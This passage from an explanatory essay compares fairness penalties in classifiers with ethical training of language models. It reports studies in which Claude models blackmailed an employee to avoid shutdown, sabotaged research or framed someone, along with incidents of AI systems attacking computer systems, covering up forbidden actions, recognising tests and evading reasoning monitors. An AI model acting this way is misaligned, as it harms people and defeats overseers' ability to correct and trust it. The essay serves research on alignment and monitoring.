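| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The penalty columns show helpfulness minus λ times the shortfall in safety. The dangerous instructions score highest when λ is small, and the refusal scores highest when it is large. General guidance scores highest only when λ is between about 0.57 and 1.67. It also scores highest under the product, which has no weight to choose. The product still trades safety for helpfulness, since an answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.5 scores higher than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness of 0.45.

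*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* also rewards indirect help, such as explaining a safer alternative. A lender's model can only approve or reject. This is one of the few ways in which ethical training may be easier for a language model, because a better answer can reduce the conflict between the two goals.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

Refusing the right chat requests is weak evidence of how an assistant will act when it has access to a company's email. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, learned this from tests built on fictional scenarios. In one, a model discovers that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the employee. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which they had no tools for taking action.

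Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried the obvious solution of training on similar cases. They generated scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, kept about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

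| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The examples in the second row all showed the right behaviour but had little effect. Examples that also explained the behaviour worked much better. In the last row's examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet training on them changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself.

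The difference was clearer in separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not improve the audit results, even when it nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests. The model trained on advice did best in the audits overall. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. A fairness penalty that closes a gap only in the training data misleads a developer in the same way.

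The success of the advice data has no real parallel in the fairness experiments, where a penalty did well if it still worked on new people facing the same decision. But the researchers also had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no additional training. The test-like cases were not rewritten this way, so the table can't show how much of the advantage comes from the advice format and how much from better answers.

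The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, none of them written about the tests. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations helped too, even though the model never needed the tools.

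These experiments mostly used imitation instead of a penalty, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts with rewards. They also tried selecting training examples with an existing reward model. This worked worse than asking a language model to check for bad behaviour, apparently because the reward model was inaccurate on situations unlike ordinary chat. A penalty based on that reward model would have had the same fault.

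Seven months later, Lindsey gave a less encouraging account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

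The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of particular training data carried over to particular tests, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and they acknowledge that their audits may have missed other failures. Lindsey offers a general judgement from wider experience with newer models, not a controlled comparison. Together, the two accounts suggest that good generalisation is possible but that a developer can't count on it.

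Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found one reason why it is hard to predict which values a model will learn from alignment training. They trained models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave them all the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. The alignment examples were evidently consistent with more than one set of values, much as an equal approval rate is consistent with either ignoring an applicant's group or adjusting for it.

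### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

Parity is a property of a population, so no single rejection accounts for the lender's 30-point approval gap, whereas an act of blackmail is wrong by itself. This makes some things easier for developers of agents and language models, who can label one act without knowing anyone's group. The impossibility theorems about base rates also do not apply, and a model can't satisfy the penalty by treating a second person equally badly.

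It also makes success harder to verify. With 1,000 applicants, a lender can measure an approval gap to within a few percentage points, which is often precise enough. An agent that behaves well in 1,000 independent tests could still misbehave 0.3% of the time, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing every test. Over a million uses, that rate would produce about 3,000 harmful acts. Some failings of language models are still statistical, such as refusing more questions in one language than in another, and the fairness results apply directly to those.

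A language model also starts with a good deal of knowledge about ethics. The lender's model has only parameters that combine income and debts, with no concept of fairness for a penalty to strengthen. In the text adventures, a classifier trained on everyday situations reduced theft and violence in games it had never seen, and a small amount of ethical advice changed how Claude acted in unrelated tests. This is the best reason to expect more from ethical training on language models than the fairness record suggests.

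The same knowledge also includes bad examples. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude sometimes treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction might. It misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. So a model can learn a set of values well without acting on them consistently.

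Open-ended output mostly makes an ethics penalty less effective. A classifier has only a few ways to close an approval gap, but an assistant can lower a harm score by refusing, being vague, or avoiding the words that raise it. It can also cause harms that nobody thought to list. But a language model can explain its choices, so developers can train the explanations as well as the choices, as Anthropic did with Claude.

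Language models may also recognise when they are being tested. A lender's model gives an application the same score whether it comes from a customer or an auditor, but a language model can respond to signs that a situation is artificial, so good test results may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one source of this problem by using models whose initial training ended before the blackmail scenario became public. Training on similar scenarios brings the problem back because the model learns what such a test looks like as well as how to behave in it.

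A model's written reasoning can help reveal whether it has recognised a test, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Penalising whatever a monitor detects can make monitoring even less dependable, because a model may learn to avoid detection while continuing the behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more work into monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.
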